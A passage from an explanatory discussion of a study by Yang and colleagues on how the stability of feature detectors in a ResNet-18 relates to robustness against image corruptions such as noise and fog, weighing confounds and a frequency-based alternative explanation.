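A low value means the detector is stable. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable detectors fell from the early layers to the later ones, under both Gaussian noise and fog. Yang and colleagues then ranked the detectors in the first stage by stability, switched off either the more stable half or the less stable half, and trained a new linear classifier on clean images. Networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy across fifteen types of corruption.

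Switching detectors off is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of cause than a correlation between networks. However, a detector that hardly responds to anything also counts as stable, and a network built on such detectors could lose little accuracy under corruption partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

A detector's stability may also result from the frequencies it responds to. A detector of smooth patterns should change little under pixel noise, and a detector of fine edges should change little under fog. Yang and colleagues score the detectors separately for each corruption, so the stable half under noise may differ from the stable half under fog. Stability is a real alternative to the frequency explanation if both halves contain mostly the same detectors, but the two explanations largely describe the same thing if the stable detectors are coarse for noise and fine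 for fog.
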